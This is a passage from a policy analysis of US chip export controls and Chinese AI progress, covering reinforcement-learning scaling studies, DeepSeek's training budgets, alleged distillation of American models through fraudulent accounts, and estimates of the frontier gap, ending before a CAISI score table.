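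For chip policy, how much reinforcement learning depends on a strong base model matters more than whether the strategies it produces are new. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control everything the model learned. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The better a model had become at predicting human moves, the better it solved puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

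In these experiments, reinforcement learning strengthened moves a model already preferred, but on hard puzzles it also sometimes raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It made wrong moves more likely too, which helps explain why the larger models' scores with 16 attempts hardly changed. More pre-training often raised those scores more than reinforcement learning with the same compute.

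Small chess models differ greatly from R1, but DeepSeek's failed attempts with smaller language models fit the same pattern. Both cases suggest that a laboratory cannot make up for weak pre-training without a lot of compute. It cannot rely on pre-training alone either, because the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning for a chess model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A laboratory short of chips would therefore be at a disadvantage in both stages.

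A laboratory can avoid much of the first disadvantage by starting from a base model that another company has published. Berkeley researchers did this for their BoxNet results, using Qwen3-14B-Base from the Chinese company Alibaba. Someone still had to pay for the pre-training, but the laboratory doing the reinforcement learning did not.

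## How much a larger reinforcement-learning budget buys

A laboratory that starts from another company's base model still has to pay for the reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, this stage took only 3.75% of the chip time that DeepSeek had spent on pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Amodei predicted that gains from so little compute would soon end, because the leading laboratories would raise their spending on reinforcement learning until companies with few chips could not keep up. He was predicting both that budgets would grow very quickly and that the extra compute would keep improving the models.

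### How fast the budgets grew

Developers needed little extra compute to train the first reasoning models. Epoch AI attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a new training method that added little training compute, which fits the Brookings argument that methods can matter more than chips. Training compute then rose quickly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1, and said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. OpenAI's chart of the increase gives no absolute amounts. Epoch AI thinks the chart almost certainly counts only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 shown used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on the AIME.

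Khatri and colleagues report a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4, two models from Elon Musk's xAI. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025, which suggests that xAI by then used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Some good reasoning models used far less compute for reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 after reinforcement learning that took less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, and the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was less than 0.01%. Both models were first trained on solutions written by other reasoning models, so Epoch AI doubts that we can learn much from their budgets about how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

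### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues, a group from Meta and several universities, ran the largest published study of what more reinforcement learning buys. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, about four times the chip time of R1-Zero on hardware a generation newer. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 steps they had the model answer each of these 16 times. The average share of right answers followed an S-shaped curve:

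R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R(C) is the resulting score and R_0 is the score at the start. A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Suppose that a model starts at 20%, that its ceiling is 70%, and that B is 1:

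| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% |
| 99 | 99% | 69.5% |

The first doublings of compute raise scores a lot and the later ones very little. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute is far behind while the curve is steep. If the leader has nine times C_mid, it scores 65% and the follower scores 44%. If both then increase their compute tenfold, they score 69.5% and 65%, and the gap shrinks from 21 points to less than 5. Followers can therefore catch up on any fixed set of problems, but the leader can use its chips on harder problems, where the curve is still steep.

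The formula predicted scores in long runs well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000, and the scores stayed close to the prediction. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted scores up to 45,000.

The researchers' own training recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%, higher than those of the recipes they copied from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. Repeated runs of ScaleRL varied by about 2 points. One small change, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised the ceiling of their starting recipe from 52% to 61%. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which distorts the ratio that GRPO relies on, and the more precise arithmetic reduces this mismatch.

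The Chinese company MiniMax developed both this precision fix and the rule that ScaleRL uses to update the weights. Khatri and colleagues count both among the three most important choices in the recipe. So a Chinese lab found methods that work at scale, as one would expect from the Brookings argument, and researchers at Meta, which has far more chips, then adopted them.

Other findings favour laboratories with more compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach, and larger batches of problems had the same effect. A laboratory with only enough compute for short runs might choose the settings that look better early and end up with a worse model. The researchers could often tell from the first part of a run which settings would end up better, but their test runs still took up to 16,000 GPU-hours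 each.

The strongest evidence that pre-training matters comes from their larger model, the mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which larger models learned more from each training sample across a range of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter model, but versions of it with better pre-training also had higher ceilings. Developers may therefore need a better base model to raise the ceiling, although more reinforcement learning can bring a model closer to it.

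### Whether the gains level off

Other researchers describe the same kind of data with a simpler formula:

R(C) = R_ref + b log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where R_ref is the score at some reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Shen and colleagues used this log-linear law because most of their runs ended long before the scores levelled off. The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the two formulas agree there and separate only later.

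The choice matters for chip controls because a laboratory with less compute catches up on a test only if scores level off. Scores must level off eventually, since none can exceed 100%, but perhaps not at any amount of compute that laboratories can afford.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws on their Qwen model. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, where the curves were almost identical, and then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both laws' forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

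Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a commercial model's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems both grow log-linearly with the number of training steps, and that accuracy also rises on tasks the model did not train on. The rise in pass@16 contrasts with the nearly flat scores of the larger chess models. But Meta did not publish the compute behind those steps, so its charts cannot show how much compute each gain required.

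These tests are too limited to settle Amodei's argument. The forecasts for language models covered a two- or threefold increase in compute, whereas he expected spending to rise from about $1 million to hundreds of millions or billions. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable log-linear forecasts over a hundredfold increase, but it measures performance with Elo ratings, which are used to rate chess players and have no maximum. They can therefore keep rising where a test score would have to level off.

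### What DeepSeek gained from a larger budget

DeepSeek increased its own spending on this stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. If that means the pre-training of the original V3, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at $2 an hour. R1's reasoning training had taken 147,000 GPU-hours. These figures show a much smaller increase than OpenAI's tenfold increase in four months, but DeepSeek gives only a minimum, so its spending may have grown by much more.

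DeepSeek describes V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. It also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning problems and with a weaker penalty for long answers. DeepSeek describes the variant's reasoning as on par with that of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table gives each model's score and, in brackets, the average length of its answers in thousands of tokens.

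| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 94.6 (13) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 84.5 (13) | 90.7 (13) | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2,537 (29) | 2,708 (22) | 2,386 (42) | 2,701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.7 (8) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
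| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 26.3 (15) | 37.7 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

The scores support the claim about Gemini in mathematics and programming contests, but not in science or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. All four models score so close to full marks on the AIME that the test barely distinguishes them. V3.2-Speciale also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a high score requires complete proofs.

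DeepSeek attributes V3.2's gains in reasoning to the larger reinforcement-learning budget and expects more compute to bring further gains. It attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations, and plans to fix this with more pre-training. It also says the gap between open and closed models appears to be widening, partly because developers of open models use too little compute for post-training.

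On tasks where a program can check the answers, DeepSeek came close to the leaders with a modest budget, which fits the case for efficient training. The results favour Amodei's side on tasks that need broad knowledge. DeepSeek's own explanation, a shortage of compute, is useful evidence because many people cite the company as proof that chips matter less. However, a laboratory may also find it easier to blame a shortage of compute than its methods.

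### How much further budgets can rise

Expanding reinforcement learning at first added little to a model's total compute because it began as a small part of training. The next table, which follows an argument by Ord, shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute changes that total, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Rise in the total |
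|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.04 | 1.38 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 82% |
| 100% (Grok 4, approximately) | 2.00 | 11.00 | 450% |

In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate at which total training compute grows. The forecast relied partly on an early estimate of R1's cost that was more than three times too high. At OpenAI's pace, however, such an error delays the slowdown by only two or three months.

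Ord also argues that the returns are poor. He compared OpenAI's charts of o1's performance against training and test-time compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training line is about half as steep, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long. A comparison of o1 with o3 fits this estimate, since o3 had ten times the reinforcement learning and needed about a third of the tokens to match o1.

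From this, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would have to increase a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. In November 2025 he expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before the costs became prohibitive. The threefold exchange rate has reasonable support, at least for OpenAI's models, but the millionfold estimate is much weaker because it combines that rate with two older estimates of how much test-time compute can substitute for training. It also assumes that methods stay the same, and the ScaleRL experiments showed that a small change in method can matter a lot.

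Laboratories were still expanding reinforcement learning in 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that the major gains in capability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. That report is second-hand, but if it is right, post-training can take more compute than pre-training when a company starts from an existing base model. In August, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, according to Willison (2026).

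A laboratory may run out of good problems before it runs out of chips. GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves, so a stronger model needs harder ones, with answers that a program can check. Reusing problems helps a little. *Learning from Less* reports that training on the same problems up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new ones. DeepSeek had an AI agent invent tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip under complicated conditions. DeepSeek kept 4,417 tasks that V3.2 had solved at least once in 100 attempts. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. Chip controls do not restrict such environments, but few laboratories could afford to spend that much on them.

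The final limit is the supply of chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that the leading laboratories were using only part of the world's AI compute, so their compute could keep growing faster than the world total if they took a larger share. Within a few years, that growth might depend on how fast the industry can make chips. American laboratories can buy more of those chips than Chinese ones can, so their lead in compute could widen for some time, even if each tenfold increase yields a smaller gain than the one before.

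Budgets did grow as Amodei predicted, but laboratories with few chips may still be able to keep up. By Ord's exchange rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement-learning compute could match the leader's results by letting its model think roughly three times as long. It would use less compute for training but need more chips to answer each question.

### Longer answers need more chips

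In Ord's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude, most of the improvement came from reasoning that was about 30 times as long. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models. A developer pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. If each answer takes 30 times the compute, the same chips can produce only a thirtieth as many answers.

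With V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek may have made up for less training with longer answers. The model roughly matched Gemini 3.0 Pro on the AIME and the two programming tests in the table, but wrote between 1.5 and 3.5 times as many tokens. Longer answers do not necessarily take more compute, because a smaller or more efficient model uses less for each token. But DeepSeek lists the extra length as a weakness, and it trained the standard V3.2 to write shorter answers, accepting lower scores in exchange for lower cost and less delay.

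DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed for long answers by using a form of sparse attention. For each new token, a small, fast component selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and the model runs the full comparison only on those. After 100,000 tokens, the model makes about 2% as many full comparisons as the older design would, though the small component still scans every earlier token.

Agents, which use tools such as a web browser over many steps, need even more compute. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, V3.2 scored 51.4 when it had to stop at its normal limit on text length. When it could summarise its work and continue, it took 364 steps on average and scored 60.2. It scored 67.6 with a simpler method, which discarded the record of earlier searches whenever space ran short.

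Repeated attempts are another large expense. For the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, DeepSeek had V3.2-Speciale write 500 solutions to each problem and submitted 50 of them. Few customers would pay for that, so a medal won this way is weak evidence of what a company could offer the public.

Laboratories with plenty of chips also try to limit how much compute their models use for reasoning. During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and the model learned to solve some problems with far fewer tokens. Meta also lets several agents work on a problem at once, which shortens the wait but does not by itself reduce the compute used.

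Reinforcement learning can reduce the cost of serving users, which favours laboratories with many users. Suppose that pre-training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning 10. Raising reinforcement-learning spending to 100 units costs another 90 and, by Ord's rate, lets the model give equally good answers with a third of the tokens. That pays off for a company that would otherwise spend more than 135 units on answering questions. The next tenfold increase costs 900 units and pays off only if the company would otherwise spend more than 1,350.

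A laboratory with few chips can serve fewer users, so it has less reason to do the extra training that would reduce the compute needed for each answer. Its model then uses more compute per answer, which supports the view that chip controls limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit what its best models can do.

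## How much of the catching up rests on stronger models' answers

A laboratory can avoid much of the cost of reinforcement learning by training its model on a stronger model's answers. This is called distillation, and it is often uncontroversial. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, gives the example of Google in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Flash versions. The dispute is about Chinese laboratories that distil American models without permission. If their progress depends on those models, it is weaker evidence that efficient training can make up for a shortage of chips.

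### Why imitation costs less than trial and error

Google researchers introduced a form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, in which the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible output. Companies that sell access to language models usually provide only text, so developers now mostly use the teacher's written answers as training data. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

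L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the question, y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, and P is the probability the student gives that token after processing everything before it. L falls as the teacher's tokens become more likely. A solution of 6,000 tokens therefore gives the student 6,000 small corrections, while a verifiable reward gives one verdict on the whole answer.

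Suppose solving a problem depends on four choices, and the student model makes each of them correctly 10% of the time. It will get all four right about once in 10,000 attempts. At 6,000 tokens per attempt, it would write about 60 million tokens before reinforcement learning had one success to reward. A teacher's solution shows all four choices in 6,000 tokens. Chips also process existing text much faster than they generate new text, because they can work on all its tokens at once.

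### The six models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek tested this on smaller models when it released R1. It took the 800,000 samples it had collected for R1's own training and fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on them. The students received no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares them with GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Codeforces rating |
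|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |

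The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but well below it in science. Larger students generally did better on every test, although all six had trained on the same answers. A follower therefore still needs a strong base model, which it must train itself or get from someone else.

Fine-tuning took little compute. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, three passes over the samples with the 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. If the chips ran as fast as they did for V3, that is about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Creating the samples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, while training R1-Zero by trial and error took 101,000.

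DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps:

| Training of the same base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1's answers | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

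The difference on the AIME is nearly four problems out of 15. Reinforcement learning brought the model only to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, which scored 50.0. This was one run with one recipe, and the ScaleRL experiments showed that small changes in method can considerably raise the ceiling on performance. Still, the distilled model did better on every test after far less training.

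The comparison does not include the cost of creating the teacher model, which a company avoids if it can collect answers from another company's model. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that major advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's text in DeepSeek's data

DeepSeek says that it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such text to the pre-training data, including in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training, for which developers often save their best material. The denial does not cover the examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune V3, some of which it reused for R1.

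American critics think the copying was deliberate. OpenAI and Microsoft claimed soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. In mid-2025, a House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create V3 and R1. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes that finding and adds that DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT. These responses are weak evidence of intent, because a model could learn to give them from ChatGPT conversations posted on the web.

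Copying stronger models' answers would help to explain DeepSeek's low reported costs, because a laboratory that copies answers needs less compute to reach the same result. FDD argues instead that the allegation of copying contradicts those costs. The GPU-hours reported for V3 are plausible for a model of its size, whatever text DeepSeek trained it on.

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning works on a base model that has never been trained on a reasoning model's answers. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Answers copied from o1 cannot explain that improvement. However, Alibaba's data could still have included older ChatGPT answers,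 and the model remained far weaker than R1.

Lewis Tunstall described other laboratories succeeding with R1's methods, which is better evidence. R1's reasoning ability therefore probably came mainly from DeepSeek's own training, although nobody outside the company can tell how much text from OpenAI's models improved the base model.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies' accusations in February 2026 mostly concern newer models. In a memo sent to the House committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also claimed in the memo, as quoted by the law and policy site Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect answers from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

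Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's output through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with the model in total, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
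|---|---:|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, use of tools, programming, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning |

It is therefore a mistake to attribute the totals to DeepSeek alone. Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts DeepSeek used.

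The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the samples it used to train smaller models to imitate R1, but researchers have had good results from as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples. Companies can also use a stronger model for more than answers to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards, and that laboratories use such access to create new tasks for reinforcement learning. A laboratory can therefore do its own reinforcement learning and still depend on a competitor's model for the tasks or the grading.

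Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts by companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini's abilities. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts and apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning. Toner lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as having reported distillation by Chinese companies, but Google does not name a Chinese laboratory in its account of these attempts.

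The White House made the same accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). He did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). He conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But he said foreign companies could still sell similar models at a lower price.

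The memo promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Uren reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the campaign against distillation a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. American officials may well be uneasy, but that has no bearing on whether the copying took place.

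Anthropic has the most detailed evidence. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and account data, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. It also says other companies had observed some of the same activity. Outsiders cannot examine those records, and Anthropic both competes with the accused companies and supports export controls. Toner still thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she says public information does not show how much they gain from it.

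### What this means for chip controls

Anthropic argues that people who do not know about the copying wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that export controls have failed. This warning is reasonable because a model trained on Claude's answers benefits from compute that Anthropic paid for. Anthropic also says that the progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it has published counts of exchanges, not measurements of how much they improved the Chinese models.

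The company also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too. But chips are only a minor obstacle to simple imitation. Even if MiniMax had collected 13 million samples as long as R1's, training a model of V3's size on them two or three times would take only about 1% of the compute used to pre-train V3. Chips matter more for pre-training a good base model and for any reinforcement learning that follows. Chip controls alone therefore leave open a way to catch up with little compute, because a Chinese laboratory can get an American model's answers without importing any chips.

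A follower that depends on a leader's answers can stay close behind. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The delay then depends mostly on how long the follower takes to collect answers, train its model and test it. But the follower cannot copy a model until it has access to it. Toner notes that the leading companies use some unreleased models in their own work, and the longer they keep a model to themselves, the further behind a follower that relies on distillation will fall.

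A student can do somewhat better than its teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on answers from an intermediate version of R1. The new model scored 78.1 on the AIME, compared with 74.0 for its teacher, probably because DeepSeek had kept only the correct answers. DeepSeek could then improve the student further with reinforcement learning, and it expects the same method to substantially improve the six small models. A Chinese laboratory could therefore catch up through distillation and then try to take the lead with its own training, but it would then need the base model and the chips that distillation had let it do without.

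Several American analysts want to combine chip controls with measures against distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation, chip smuggling and renting chips abroad as ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute. Uren criticises the White House memo for leaving out chip controls, which he considers the government's most effective tool. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, also asks for rules that address the link between distillation and access to chips.

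American companies cannot easily stop the copying while they sell their models to the public. Toner warns that stricter checks would also block legitimate customers and could make American companies less competitive. Safeguards may still slow some laboratories that are trying to catch up, and according to some accounts they are why GLM-5.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was delayed. But a laboratory that loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can still learn from open-weight models such as R1.

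### Original work by Chinese laboratories

Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason Chinese companies keep up. She told the Senate that their scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that China's advances come solely from theft. She thinks several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much. For example, researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and in 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages.

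Published methods support her. DeepSeek did not get GRPO or the design of V3 from a chatbot's answers. Those answers can be used to train another model to respond similarly, but they do not reveal how the chatbot's developers designed or trained it. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of by far the most copying, also developed the precision fix used in ScaleRL.

Access to stronger models' answers is also too common to explain the success of a few Chinese laboratories. Google found companies all over the world trying to copy Gemini, yet very few companies outside the United States and China have models close to the best. The companies that do well also have strong base models, skilled engineers and enough compute to use what they copy. Distillation has probably shortened the time Chinese laboratories need to match American models, though the evidence does not show by how many months. The effect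 is probably greatest in programming and tool use, which made up most of the activity Anthropic detected.

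## How far Chinese models trail American ones

If chip controls slow Chinese laboratories down, their models should take longer to match the best American ones. Estimates of this lag, the frontier gap, range from about two to eight months for 2026. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

### Turning scores into months

Let C(t) be the best Chinese score on some test at date t, and A(s) the best American score at date s. The gap is

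G(t) = t − (the earliest s for which A(s) ≥ C(t)).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) applied this kind of rule to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, and the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore show a shorter lag than one made a month later.

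The calculation also covers only American scores that Chinese models have already matched. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best American score to 368, but the lag would still have been 93 days if the model had scored 340 or 500. Nobody knows yet how long Chinese models will take to reach 368.

Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese score often falls between two American ones. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag can then be counted from the American model just above or just below it, or measured by fitting smooth lines to both countries' scores. Raschka counts from the first American model that matched or beat the Chinese score. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, and treats scores within one point as equal.

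The choice of rule can nearly halve the measured gap. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, almost matching the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, so the gap is eight months by Raschka's rule. It is less than five months by Epoch AI's rule, because no American model scored more than a point higher until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

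Estimating the lag from a smooth trend line also makes it longer. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

### From R1 to the summer of 2026

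Before reasoning models, DeepSeek needed about seven months to match a leading American model. Its V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on a set of tests that SemiAnalysis combined. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, scored 95.5.

The lag was shorter for DeepSeek's R1. Raschka puts it at 130 days, which implies a count from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI announced o1. R1 also roughly matched the stronger December version of o1 on the test results DeepSeek published, and counting from that version gives a lag of only 34 days. On Epoch AI's broader index, however, R1 scored 139 and o1 143. DeepSeek first came within a point of o1 on that index with an update to R1 in May 2025, more than five months after o1's full release.

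Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and it never fell below four months. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. DeepSeek described its V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, but V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index at the time, below o3's 146.8. These scores are inexact, and Epoch AI later revised V3.2's to 146.5, a difference of about a month and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

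When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that it trailed the frontier in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) bases this estimate on standard reasoning tests, where the Pro model, at its highest reasoning effort, did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate covers only reasoning. The paper also reports that V4 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge and is slightly behind the leading closed models on agent tasks.

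In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but only 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed much like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier (Import AI, 2026). On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

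### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

Its evaluation of V4 Pro is the fullest. CAISI (2026) ran nine tests in five fields and gave these scores, in per cent except for the overall rating:

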